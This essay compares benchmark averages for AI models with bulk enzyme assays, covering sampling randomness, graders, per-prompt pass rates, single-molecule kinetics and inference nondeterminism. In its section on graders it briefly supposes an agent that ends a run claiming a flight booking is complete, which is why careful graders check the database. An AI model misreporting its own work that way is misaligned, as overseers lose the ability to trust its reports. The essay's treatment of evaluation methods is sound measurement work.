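# Averages and single instances: what benchmark scores hide about rare failures in AI systems, compared with single-molecule enzyme measurements

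## What is averaged in an enzyme assay and in a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks on which developers and outside testers measure an AI model's performance. They usually publish the result as one number, such as 83%, which is an average over many outputs. Biochemists have long relied on similar averages, measuring how fast an enzyme works by recording the combined activity of an enormous number of molecules. When more sensitive methods let them follow single molecules, they found that the molecules behaved less evenly than the average had suggested. It matters whether something similar is true of AI models, because a failure can be rare enough to barely change the average and still do serious harm.

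### Enzymes, in bulk and one at a time

An enzyme is a protein molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. It binds another molecule, called its substrate, converts it into a product, releases the product and can then start again. Each completed cycle is called a turnover. The bacterial enzyme β-galactosidase, which splits certain sugars, performs 100 to 1,000 turnovers a second, according to *Enzyme Molecules in Solitary Confinement* (Liebherr and Gorris, 2014), a review of single-molecule methods.

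An enzyme assay is a laboratory procedure for measuring this activity. In the ordinary version, a bulk measurement, the biochemist mixes enzyme and substrate in solution and measures how fast the concentration of product rises, which gives the reaction rate. Liebherr and Gorris put the number of enzyme molecules in such a measurement at 10^12 to 10^18 or more. If a solution holds 10^12 enzyme molecules and 5 × 10^14 molecules of product appear every second, the average enzyme molecule completes 500 turnovers per second. The reading would be the same if half of the enzyme molecules were inactive and the other half each completed 1,000 turnovers per second.

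Biochemists usually repeat the assay at several substrate concentrations. The rate climbs as they add substrate and then levels off. The Michaelis–Menten equation, which dates from 1913, summarises this curve in two numbers that describe the enzyme population as a whole: the maximum rate, and the substrate concentration at which the rate is half the maximum.

To watch one molecule, an experimenter needs a substrate that stays dark under a laser until the enzyme converts it into a fluorescent product. A single fluorescent molecule can emit up to a million photons before the light destroys it, enough for a good microscope to detect. Reducing the background is harder. The surrounding solution also scatters light, so experimenters illuminate as small a volume as they can. *Zooming in on enzyme kinetics* (Physics Today, 2006) describes an experiment in which Sunney Xie's group at Harvard tethered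 one molecule of β-galactosidase and recorded a burst of fluorescence for each product molecule. Such a measurement yields a list of the times at which turnovers occurred. The gap between two successive turnovers is called a waiting time, and the molecule's rate is one divided by its mean waiting time. If the gaps average 5 milliseconds, the molecule completes 200 turnovers a second.

Another technique measures the buildup of fluorescent product instead of individual flashes. The experimenter spreads a very dilute enzyme solution over thousands of tiny wells, each holding a few femtolitres (a femtolitre is 10^-15 litres), and tracks the fluorescence in each. The enzyme molecules land in the wells at random. With one molecule for every twenty wells, about 95% of the wells stay empty and nearly all of the rest hold exactly one. This gives a separate rate for each of hundreds of molecules, but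 not the moment of each turnover.

### How a language model arrives at an output

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

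The prompt is the fixed input to this process. It consists of a question or task, together with its instructions and context. A run is one output generated from a prompt. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single differing word between two runs on the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, explains that the software divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In an invented example, three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the first token rises to 87% and the third falls below 2%. At temperature 2, the first falls to 51% and the third rises to 19%. Temperature changes the chance of an unlikely token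 without changing the ranking, and here the third token is more than ten times as likely at temperature 2 as at 0.5.

In practice, outputs still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns of this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and gives batching as one cause. A provider's servers process many requests together, and how the requests are grouped can slightly change the results of the arithmetic.

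Testers cannot choose a temperature with many recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out of their requests. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the Nette software project, reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that include it, while Google's Gemini silently ignores it. Testers therefore mostly have to accept the randomness, and they can estimate its size by running the same prompt more than once.

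Results can vary more from run to run when the model works as an agent, calling tools such as a web browser or a database and using the results to decide each next step. An agent's whole attempt at a task also counts as one run, even if it takes hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones.

### From runs to a score

A program, another model or a person can grade whether a run succeeded or failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes what each kind of grader is good for. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form. Models handle free text better, but their verdicts vary from one grading to the next. Human experts are slow and expensive. What the grader checks matters as much as the kind of grader. An agent that books flights may end its run with a message that the booking is complete,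 but a careful grader ignores this and checks the database for a reservation.

Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a test and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure. A score is an average of such verdicts, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Most verdicts are also very coarse, because pass-or-fail grading can record a harmless slip and dangerous advice the same way.

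A benchmark contains prompts, and each prompt has one or more runs. Other publications use different names for these. Anthropic calls a prompt a "task" and a run a "trial", while *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls them an "instance" and a "sample". The following table shows an invented benchmark of four prompts with five runs each.

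| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 80% |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | 40% |

Sixteen of the twenty runs passed, so the benchmark score is 80%. Averaging each row to get a pass rate for each prompt, then averaging the four pass rates in the last column, gives the same figure because every prompt has the same number of runs. Someone who sees only the 80% cannot work out the individual pass rates, and so cannot know that the model fails on prompt D more often than it succeeds.

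Milletarì and Kundu, of Microsoft, arrange their data in the same kind of grid and also group the prompts into scenarios, such as retail or banking. They describe the averaging as coarse-graining, a physics term for replacing a detailed description with a broader one. They give the example of a fluid, which a physicist can treat as many separate constituents or as one continuous substance. The broader description makes collective behaviour easier to see but loses detail.

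Their own data show how much detail an average can hide. They compared a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after additional training on business tasks. In the banking scenario, its average pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it improved on only 69 of the 104 tasks, got worse on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Only 46 of the 97 changes were clearly larger than chance would produce. Because that count combines gains and losses, we can't tell how many of the 28 declines were real.

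Many published scores come from too few runs per prompt to show how often a model succeeds on each one. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), in the fall of 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran AIME25, a set of 30 mathematics problems, ten times, but ran MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once. This is reasonable if the aim is a precise average, because a large number of questions already evens out much of the luck. But when a model answers a question correctly in a single run, readers can't tell whether it would always succeed on that question or only half the time.

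A benchmark average can also have two meanings, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It can describe performance on only the questions in the benchmark, or it can estimate performance on the much larger population of similar questions the benchmark could have included. People usually want the estimate, which is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score.

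### The mean and the distribution

The average in all these cases is the mean, which is the sum of the values divided by the number of values. A distribution gives more information than the mean because it shows which values occur and how often.

Two bus lines can have the same mean waiting time of ten minutes but different risks of a long wait. On the first, every wait lasts ten minutes. On the second, nine waits out of ten last five minutes and the other lasts 55, which gives a mean of (9 × 5 + 55) / 10 = 10 minutes. The second line is riskier for a passenger with a train to catch. Its 55-minute waits form the tail of the distribution, the part that holds the rare, extreme values. Someone who rides the second line only two or three times may well never have a 55-minute wait and may conclude that it is the better line.

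An average benchmark score can hide the same kind of difference. NIST compared two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one of word problems about simple tables of data and one that asks whether logical statements are valid. The models in the study averaged about 83% on both sets. On the table problems, their results varied less when the same question was repeated, and more from one question to another, than on the logic problems. A user who asked the same table problem twice would therefore be more likely to get answers that were both right or both wrong than a user who repeated a logic problem.

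The mean is still the right statistic for a buyer who wants to know how a model typically performs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it for that purpose and suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also advises testers to keep full records of their runs, because a summary figure alone is not sufficient.

Bulk enzyme assays average over a vast number of molecules, which concealed how widely a single molecule's activity fluctuates over time. With AI models, the worry is that a benchmark average could hide failures that are both rare and severe. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts with ten runs each produces 10,000 verdicts. One disastrous run among them lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which would disappear when the score is rounded. Whether real models have such failures is an empirical question, and so is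 whether benchmark averages conceal them in the same way that bulk assays concealed the behaviour of single enzyme molecules.

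## What did single enzyme molecules show that bulk measurements had hidden?

Measurements of single enzyme molecules showed that the reaction rate differed from one molecule to the next and also changed over time within the same molecule. For most of the twentieth century, biochemists had little reason to suspect this, because the Michaelis–Menten equation closely fitted most of their bulk results with only two adjustable numbers. The average still followed the equation despite the variation, and a short derivation helps to explain how.

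### The equation for a population and for one molecule

The equation comes from a simple scheme in which a free enzyme molecule binds a substrate molecule to form a complex. The complex then either falls apart, leaving the substrate unchanged, or completes the reaction and releases the product. Three rate constants describe these steps: k₁ for binding, k₋₁ for falling apart, and k₂ for completing the reaction (the catalytic step).

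In a bulk assay, complexes soon form as fast as they disappear. With E, S and C for the concentrations of free enzyme, substrate and complex, this balance is

k₁ × E × S = (k₋₁ + k₂) × C

Every enzyme molecule is either free or part of a complex, so the total enzyme concentration is E + C. Solving for C, multiplying by k₂ and dividing by the total gives the rate per enzyme molecule:

rate = k₂ × S / (S + K), where K = (k₋₁ + k₂) / k₁

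K, the Michaelis constant, is the substrate concentration that gives half the maximum rate. The maximum rate is k₂, which the enzyme approaches when substrate is so plentiful that a new molecule binds almost as soon as the last one has left.

Concentrations mean nothing for a single enzyme molecule, so Kou, Cherayil and colleagues (2005), in *Single-Molecule Michaelis-Menten Equations*, replaced them with the probabilities that the molecule is free or part of a complex at a given moment. They solved the resulting equations exactly, but the mean waiting time also follows from a shorter argument. A free enzyme molecule takes 1/(k₁ × S) on average to bind a substrate molecule. The complex then lasts 1/(k₋₁ + k₂) on average and yields a product with probability k₂/(k₋₁ + k₂), so one turnover takes an average of (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₂ bindings. Multiplying the number of bindings by the time each one takes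 gives

mean waiting time = (S + K) / (k₂ × S)

The mean waiting time of a single molecule is the reciprocal of the bulk rate per enzyme molecule. For β-galactosidase, later experimenters used values of 50 million per molar per second for k₁, 18,300 per second for k₋₁ and 730 per second for k₂. With these values, about one binding in 26 leads to a product, and the mean waiting time at a substrate concentration of 100 micromolar is 6.6 milliseconds.

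Single-molecule records show the distribution of waiting times between turnovers, which the bulk rate leaves out. If the rate constants never change and one step is much slower than the others, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a turnover in the next millisecond then stays the same however long the molecule has already waited.

Kou and colleagues summarise departures from this pattern with the randomness parameter, which is the variance of the waiting times divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 for an exponential distribution. If each turnover requires two slow steps in a row, the waits become more regular and the parameter drops below 1, to 0.5 when both steps are equally slow. It can rise above 1 if the rate changes. Suppose half of a molecule's turnovers happen while it is fast, with a mean wait of 1 millisecond, and half while it is slow, with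 a mean wait of 4 milliseconds. The overall mean is 2.5 milliseconds and the randomness parameter is about 1.7. A steady molecule with the same mean wait would have a parameter of 1, but the two would be indistinguishable in a bulk assay.

### A fluorescent enzyme with a memory

The review *Insights in Enzyme Function and Regulation from Single Molecule Studies* (2013) traces single-enzyme experiments to the 1960s, when Rotman enclosed β-galactosidase molecules in tiny water droplets surrounded by oil. Lasers later made such experiments precise, but it was 1998 before anyone recorded a molecule's turnovers in sequence and showed that its rate changed. Orrit (2023), in *Dynamic Heterogeneity in the Optical Signals from Single Nano-Objects*, credits Sunney Xie's group with the first such demonstration.

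Xie, Peter Lu and Luying Xun chose cholesterol oxidase, a bacterial enzyme that uses oxygen to oxidise cholesterol. Its active site, where the reaction takes place, contains FAD, a compound that fluoresces in one chemical state and is dark in the other. Cholesterol converts the FAD to its dark state, and oxygen restores the bright one. Each turnover therefore switches the enzyme's own fluorescence off and back on, so the experimenters did not need a fluorescent substrate.

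They held the molecules in a gel that was 99% water, which kept the enzyme from drifting away but let it rotate and let the much smaller substrate molecules through. The laser eventually destroyed the FAD, but some recordings captured more than 500 turnovers before that. Several checks supported interpreting the blinking as turnovers. The blinking almost vanished without cholesterol, its rate did not depend on the laser's brightness, and its average rate matched bulk assays.

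The length of each bright period is the waiting time for the cholesterol half of the reaction. The group replaced cholesterol with a related compound that reacts more slowly, so that the catalytic step would be the slowest. They compared 33 molecules, averaging each one's rate over 10 to 20 minutes, and found a broad spread of rates. Such lasting differences between molecules of the same enzyme are called static disorder. The group suggested that some molecules might have been chemically damaged but left the cause open.

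Dynamic disorder, a change over time in the rate of one molecule, was harder to establish. A histogram of waiting times discards their order, and these recordings were too noisy for its shape to be conclusive. The group therefore compared each bright period with the next one. Short periods tended to follow short ones and long periods tended to follow long ones, which would not happen if turnovers were independent. The pattern disappeared for periods ten turnovers apart. Static disorder alone would not explain that disappearance, because a molecule that is always slow would produce long periods at any separation.

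Researchers call this effect molecular memory. In one molecule the correlation faded with a time constant of about 1 second, or 1.6 turnovers, so its rate persisted briefly and then drifted. The group looked for the cause in the enzyme's conformation, the protein's three-dimensional shape. Without substrate, the colour of the FAD's fluorescence fluctuated with a time constant of 1.3 seconds, which suggests that the shape around the active site was changing at about the same pace as the rate.

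The match in timing is good evidence for that explanation, but the recordings did not settle how many shapes the enzyme takes. A model with two shapes, one five times as fast as the other, reproduced the memory, and so did a model with a continuous range of shapes in which the standard deviation of the rate was 70% of its mean. The fluctuation appeared only in the catalytic step, not in the binding of cholesterol or in the half of the reaction that uses oxygen.

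### Lasting differences between molecules

A sample of 33 molecules is large enough to detect static disorder but small for measuring it. In *Distinct and Long-Lived Activity States of Single Enzyme Molecules*, Rissin, Gorris and Walt (2008) used an array of 50,000 femtolitre wells to follow about 200 molecules of β-galactosidase in each experiment. They measured the accumulated product every 15 seconds for two minutes. Each interval covered thousands of turnovers, so brief fluctuations would average out, leaving the molecule's longer-term rate.

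The standard deviation of these rates was 30% of the mean. At the average maximum rate of 916 turnovers per second, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 640 to 1,190.

Rissin and colleagues also concluded that the molecules differ in the catalytic step, because the spread in their rates was about 30% at 25, 50 and 150 micromolar substrate. If the molecules differed mainly in how well they bind substrate, the spread should have shrunk as substrate became plentiful and binding stopped limiting the rate. When they repeatedly opened and resealed the wells, they found the active molecules in new, random positions, which is evidence against some molecules being slow because they had stuck to a wall.

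The maximum rate averaged 916 ± 58 per second across single molecules, which agreed well with the 888 ± 87 measured in a bulk assay. The Michaelis constants agreed less closely, at 76 ± 12 micromolar for the single-molecule average and 117 ± 23 for the bulk assay. Rissin and colleagues count this as agreement too, though the two error ranges do not quite overlap.

Whether a difference counts as static depends partly on how long the experimenter watches. Orrit explains that a rate looks fixed if it changes over times much longer than the experiment, while changes much faster than the reaction average out. A molecule that switched between fast and slow once an hour would look static in a two-minute recording. Experimenters see dynamic disorder when the rate changes on timescales between these extremes.

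### Twenty thousand turnovers of one molecule

At Harvard, Xie's group later obtained much longer records from tethered β-galactosidase than cholesterol oxidase had given. English, Min and colleagues (2006), in *Ever-fluctuating single enzyme molecules*, used a substrate that the enzyme splits to release resorufin, a fluorescent dye. Every turnover supplied a new dye molecule, so recording could continue even though the laser destroyed old ones. The longest traces contained about 20,000 turnovers. The enzyme limited their length because it consists of four linked units and falls apart after several hours.

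A flexible polymer held each enzyme molecule to a plastic bead about half a micrometre wide, which the experimenters could find under a microscope. They prepared the beads so that more than 95% carried no active enzyme, which made it very unlikely that any bead carried two. A weak laser beam focused on the bead excited each resorufin molecule the enzyme made. The resorufin drifted out of focus within half a millisecond, so it appeared as a brief flash.

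Stray resorufin in the solution would have hidden these flashes, so the group lit the surrounding area with a second, far stronger beam that destroyed stray dye before it reached the focus. This cut the background at least a hundredfold. They also confirmed that a chemical inhibitor of the enzyme abolished the signal, that beads without enzyme gave none, and that attaching the enzyme to beads did not alter its activity in bulk.

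At low substrate concentrations, the waiting times between turnovers looked exponential. At 100 micromolar, there were too many long waits for a single exponential, so the group needed a mixture of many, called a multiexponential. They note that the excess, which lay in the tail of the distribution, is difficult to see without more than 3,000 turnovers. The randomness parameter was 1 at low concentrations and rose above 1 at higher ones.

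English and colleagues attributed the change to a shift in which step is slowest. When substrate is scarce, they argued, the molecule spends most of its time unbound, and the binding rate is steady. When substrate is plentiful, the catalytic step takes up most of the time, so fluctuations in its rate become visible. Later work challenged part of this explanation.

The order of the turnovers gave further evidence. At 100 micromolar, as with cholesterol oxidase, long waits tended to follow long waits, and short waits tended to follow short ones. The group also calculated the average rate over successive blocks of 50 turnovers. At 100 micromolar, their fit to these averages had a mean of 170 per second and a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. If the rate were constant and the waits exponentially distributed, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 14%. At 20 micromolar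 it was 12%, about what chance would produce.

To find out how long the fluctuations lasted, the group measured how strongly the brightness at one moment correlated with the brightness some time later. This calculation uses the raw brightness, so it worked at 380 micromolar even though the flashes came too quickly to separate. The correlation faded rapidly at first and then very gradually, over times from a millisecond to ten seconds. All 23 molecules examined at this concentration behaved similarly.

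Despite these fluctuations, the mean waiting times followed the Michaelis–Menten equation. The single-molecule fit gave a maximum rate of 730 ± 80 per second and a Michaelis constant of 390 ± 60 micromolar, while the bulk assay gave 740 ± 60 per second and 380 ± 40 micromolar. The single-molecule values are partly extrapolated, because the group could time individual turnovers only at substrate concentrations up to 100 micromolar, about a quarter of the Michaelis constant. Still, comparing the two curves would not reveal how much the individual molecules fluctuated.

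### Why the bulk curve looked normal

Suppose a molecule has several shapes, each with its own k₂, and changes shape slowly enough to complete many turnovers in each. In each shape, the mean waiting time is a fixed amount plus another fixed amount divided by the substrate concentration. Averaging over the shapes gives an expression of the same form, so the curve still fits the Michaelis–Menten equation exactly, but its two constants describe the mixture of shapes rather than any one shape.

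The maximum rate is now one divided by the average of 1/k₂, which is called the harmonic mean of k₂. In the invented example above, the molecule had waits of 1 and 4 milliseconds, which correspond to rates of 1,000 and 250 per second. Their arithmetic mean is 625 per second, but the mean wait of 2.5 milliseconds gives a rate of 400 per second, which is the harmonic mean.

English and colleagues carried out this calculation for β-galactosidase. They described the spread of k₂ with a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump whose form depends on two numbers, a shape and a scale. Their fit gave a shape of 4.2 and a scale of 220 per second:

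arithmetic mean = 4.2 × 220 = 924 per second

harmonic mean = (4.2 − 1) × 220 = 704 per second

The paper gives 715 for the harmonic mean, probably calculated from unrounded values. Either figure is consistent with the measured 730 ± 80, while the arithmetic mean of 924 is well outside that range. The fitted distribution has a standard deviation of about 450 per second, nearly half of its arithmetic mean. Two variants of an enzyme with the same arithmetic mean of k₂ would have different bulk rates if one had a wider spread of k₂.

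Bulk assays don't underestimate how fast enzymes work. They give a correct average but leave out the spread. Min, Gopich and colleagues, who include English, Kou and Xie, warn in *When Does the Michaelis-Menten Equation Hold for Fluctuating Enzymes?* (2006) that the term "harmonic mean" may mislead, because the weights in the average themselves depend on k₂. Half of the invented molecule's turnovers are slow, but slow turnovers take four times as long, so with plentiful substrate the molecule spends 80% of its time in the slow shape. Averaged over time, its rate is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 250 = 400 per second, an ordinary arithmetic mean. The same conversion turns the gamma distribution's 704 into an ordinary average over time.

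Min and colleagues also revised the explanation for the good fit. Slow changes of shape do not guarantee a Michaelis–Menten curve, because the equation can fail if the free enzyme and the complex both change shape slowly and at similar speeds. They thought it more plausible that the β-galactosidase complex falls apart much faster than it completes the reaction, in which case the equation holds whatever the speed of the shape changes. The estimated rates, 18,300 per second for falling apart and 730 per second for completing the reaction, satisfy this condition, though the first came from fitting and not from direct measurement. An indirect check, which assumed that binding is about as fast as diffusion allows, also supported this explanation.

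This revision undermines part of the earlier account. If only about one binding in 26 succeeds, k₂ affects the waiting time even when substrate is scarce, because a slower catalytic step means more failed bindings per turnover. Waiting times divided by their mean should then have the same distribution at every substrate concentration. When Min and colleagues replotted the data this way, the four curves roughly coincided. They wrote that it had been "premature" to conclude that the distribution changes from exponential to multiexponential as substrate increases.

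In the experiment, the randomness parameter rose with concentration. Kundu, Saha and Gangopadhyay (2024), in *A minimal kinetic model for the interpretation of complex catalysis*, point out that the gamma model cannot reproduce this rise. With the fitted shape parameter of 4.2, it predicts a randomness parameter of roughly 1.9 at all the concentrations tested. They had more success with a model in which the enzyme switches among three shapes 10 to 50 times a second, which matched the waiting-time histograms, the means and the randomness parameter together.

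But their model has 21 adjustable rates, so a good fit is weak evidence that the enzyme has three shapes. English and colleagues had reported from simulations that even ten shapes were inconsistent with their data. The review *Shedding Light on Protein Folding, Structural and Functional Dynamics* leans towards simpler models, arguing that a few distinct states may be enough for many enzymes. The evidence that β-galactosidase fluctuates is much stronger than the evidence for any particular model of how it fluctuates.

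Bulk measurements sometimes reveal this sort of behaviour. In the simulations in *Dynamic Disorder in Quasi-Equilibrium Enzymatic Systems*, slow fluctuations in an enzyme that needs two substrates could visibly distort the bulk curve, so that adding more of one substrate eventually lowered the rate. Orrit describes bulk experiments on the protein myoglobin at about 100 to 200 kelvin, which showed that carbon monoxide rebinds to it over times ranging from microseconds to minutes. The experiments could not show whether the molecules differed from one another or each molecule changed over time.

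### Could the analysis have produced the fluctuations?

A detector records photons, and software has to identify which of them belong to a turnover. The usual method is to count photons in short time bins and treat a bin as "on" if the count exceeds a threshold. Terentyeva, Engelkamp and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Disorder in Single-Enzyme Experiments*, tested this method on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true time of every turnover. They simulated an enzyme that switched between two shapes, quickly in one version and slowly enough to produce dynamic disorder in the other. They then added photon noise at 16 combinations of signal and background strength.

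The threshold often split one noisy flash into several, and the gaps between the pieces were counted as very short waiting times. These extra short waits made the histogram deviate from a single exponential, and researchers had taken such deviation as a hallmark of dynamic disorder.

Terentyeva and colleagues compared thresholding with change-point analysis, which looks for moments when the rate of photon arrivals changes by more than chance can explain, and needs no bins or threshold. Change-point analysis had the opposite fault to thresholding, missing many short waits when the signal was weak. Even in the clearest recordings, both methods reduced the measured correlation between neighbouring waits to about half its true strength. Neither produced false correlations for the simulated enzyme that had none.

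Thresholding performed worse on real data than on simulated data. The group analysed a 1,000-second recording of α-chymotrypsin, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins. Thresholding found 25,556 turnovers with a mean wait of 38 milliseconds, while change-point analysis found 13,761 with a mean wait of 69 milliseconds. Neighbouring waits were correlated only in the thresholded version. The group attributed this correlation to the threshold, which probably produced it because real flashes vary in brightness more than the simulated ones did. They found no sign of dynamic disorder in this enzyme and called for a critical re-examination of the correlations reported in other enzymes.

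They were partly criticizing their own earlier position. Three of them had co-written *Do enzymes sleep and work?* (2006), which took single-enzyme studies to suggest that dynamic disorder is a general feature of enzymes.

The chymotrypsin experiment could have missed a weak memory. Its signal was only about 2.5 times the background, in the range where the group says flashes are hardest to separate from gaps. At that signal level, change-point analysis loses short waits and part of any correlation. The group acknowledges that its result does not rule out changes in the enzyme's shape during the reaction.

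For β-galactosidase, the objection applies to the waiting-time histograms and the correlations between neighbouring waits, because English and colleagues used a threshold to find the flashes. It also applies to the three-shape model, which Kundu and colleagues fitted to the same histograms. It applies much less to the correlations in raw brightness, which don't depend on deciding where a flash begins or ends. Those correlations supplied the range from a millisecond to ten seconds, and they vanished when no enzyme was in the laser's focus. English and colleagues also calculated the randomness parameter from brightness alone, and it again exceeded 1 at high concentrations. The evidence for fluctuation in β-galactosidase therefore still holds, though the exact shape of its waiting-time distribution is less certain than it first appeared.

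### Evidence from other proteins

Later experimenters tried to address the statistical problem more directly. Orrit, who accepts that thresholds can easily introduce artefacts, describes work by Pradhan and colleagues on azurin, a small, rigid protein that carries electrons. They attached a dye that is bright when the protein is in one state and dark when it is in the other. Single waiting times vary widely by chance, so they averaged ten consecutive ones at a time and compared the averages with simulations in which the rates stayed constant. About 95% of the averages should have fallen within a certain range if the real rates were constant too, but a large fraction fell outside it.

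Another experiment in Orrit's survey tracked Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, by attaching two gold particles to it whose colour depends on the distance between them. Unlike fluorescent dyes, gold does not bleach, so the recordings could last up to 24 hours. The protein alternated between periods of frequent opening and closing and long periods in which it barely moved. A recording of only a few minutes could have made it look permanently active or permanently still.

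The enzyme QSOX, which helps other proteins form stabilising chemical bonds, offers a possible mechanism for dynamic disorder. *Single-molecule spectroscopy exposes hidden states in an enzymatic electron relay* (2015), by Grossman, Aviram and colleagues, used pairs of dyes to track the distance between parts of the molecule and found a state that no earlier experiment had detected. *Slow domain reconfiguration causes power-law kinetics in a two-state enzyme* (2018) reported that QSOX opens and closes with a much wider range of waiting times than an exponential distribution would give, because the open enzyme moves slowly among many loose arrangements of its parts. These experiments measured movement, not turnovers, so they make dynamic disorder in QSOX plausible but did not measure it in the reaction rate.

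An enzyme can move constantly and still have a steady rate. *Allosteric communication between ligand binding domains modulates substrate inhibition in adenylate kinase* reports that the enzyme opens and closes many times before it completes a single turnover. Each waiting time between turnovers therefore averages over many changes of shape. *Interplay between conformational dynamics and substrate binding regulates enzymatic activity* similarly concludes that once adenylate kinase's movements are much faster than the reaction, their exact speed no longer matters, and the rate depends on how much time the enzyme spends in each shape.

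Researchers can now also record single enzyme molecules without a fluorescent label. *Quantifying the Characteristic Turnover Frequency of an Individual Redox Enzyme* reports measurements of electrical conductance through single molecules. The inferred turnover rates were about three times the bulk average for both enzymes tested. The experimenters interpret the difference as a sign of dynamic disorder, but it is weaker evidence than a change in rate within one recording, because inactive molecules in the bulk sample would also lower the bulk average.

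Orrit considers both static and dynamic disorder well documented in proteins and expects them to be the rule in complex molecules. The evidence from β-galactosidase, cholesterol oxidase and azurin supports the claim that they are well documented. The expectation that they are the rule is more of an extrapolation, given the negative result for chymotrypsin and the fast movements of adenylate kinase. Testing it will require long, clean recordings of many more enzymes.

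## What in an AI system corresponds to a single molecule?

An enzyme solution contains many molecules of the same kind, so biochemists knew what to isolate once they had the instruments. AI testers could choose a running copy of the model, a prompt, or one long conversation or agent run as the unit. A running copy most resembles a molecule, but the copies are so nearly identical that they show little disorder. Prompts differ from one another in lasting ways, as molecules do in static disorder, but they have no memory. A long conversation or agent run does have memory, because each step builds on earlier ones.

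The table shows what the enzyme terms would mean in each case.

| Unit | Counterpart of a turnover | Static disorder | Dynamic disorder | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | one run | some copies always fail more often than others | a copy's failure rate changes over time | a failure makes the copy's next run likelier to fail |
| Prompt | one run | some prompts always fail more often than others | a prompt's failure probability changes over time | a failure makes the next run on that prompt likelier to fail |
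| Long conversation or agent run | one step | some runs have a higher error rate throughout | the error rate changes during the run | an error makes later errors likelier |

### A running copy of the model

A provider runs a popular model on many computers at once. All the copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine the probability of each token. The copies can differ only in how their hardware and software carry out the arithmetic, whereas two enzyme molecules can differ in shape or because one is damaged.

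These differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 first, it gets 0.1. A server divides up its sums in a way that is fast for the size of the batch, so other people's traffic can change the order of the additions, and with it the answer, even at temperature zero.

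Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending the model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for serving models.

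Different wording does not necessarily mean a different failure rate. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that combined two types of processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. In a common 16-bit number format, the model's score on 30 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. In a 32-bit format, the score was the same on every set-up.

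The nine-point difference shrank when Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged over repeated runs, which suggests that it was not static disorder. Lasting differences between set-ups would have remained however many runs the group averaged. Across six set-ups, the standard deviation was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64, and chance alone could produce differences this small. Rissin and colleagues, by contrast, found lasting differences of 30% of the mean among β-galactosidase molecules.

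Yuan and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and providers' systems vary in more ways than their test setup. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver versions and software updates among the other causes of numerical differences. Server load, and with it batch size, also changes from minute to minute. This is a kind of dynamic disorder, though a small one if batch size matters as little as it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. A copy has no memory between requests, because answering does not change its weights, and earlier text affects a new answer only if the software includes it in the prompt.

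A provider can also replace a model without announcing it or changing its name. The replacement could change failure rates much more than rounding does, but because it would have new weights, this is closer to swapping in a different enzyme than to a fluctuation in one molecule.

### A prompt

Prompts can differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, treats every run on a prompt as an independent trial with a failure probability that depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. The measured probabilities varied substantially between prompts. If none of the three factors changes, a prompt that fails 10% of the time today should still fail 10% of the time next month. The differences between prompts are therefore a close counterpart of static disorder in enzymes.

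Agent tasks show lasting differences too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, has published the results of individual runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of these results. In 83% of the cases where a model attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts were independent. The model's success therefore depended heavily on which task it was given.

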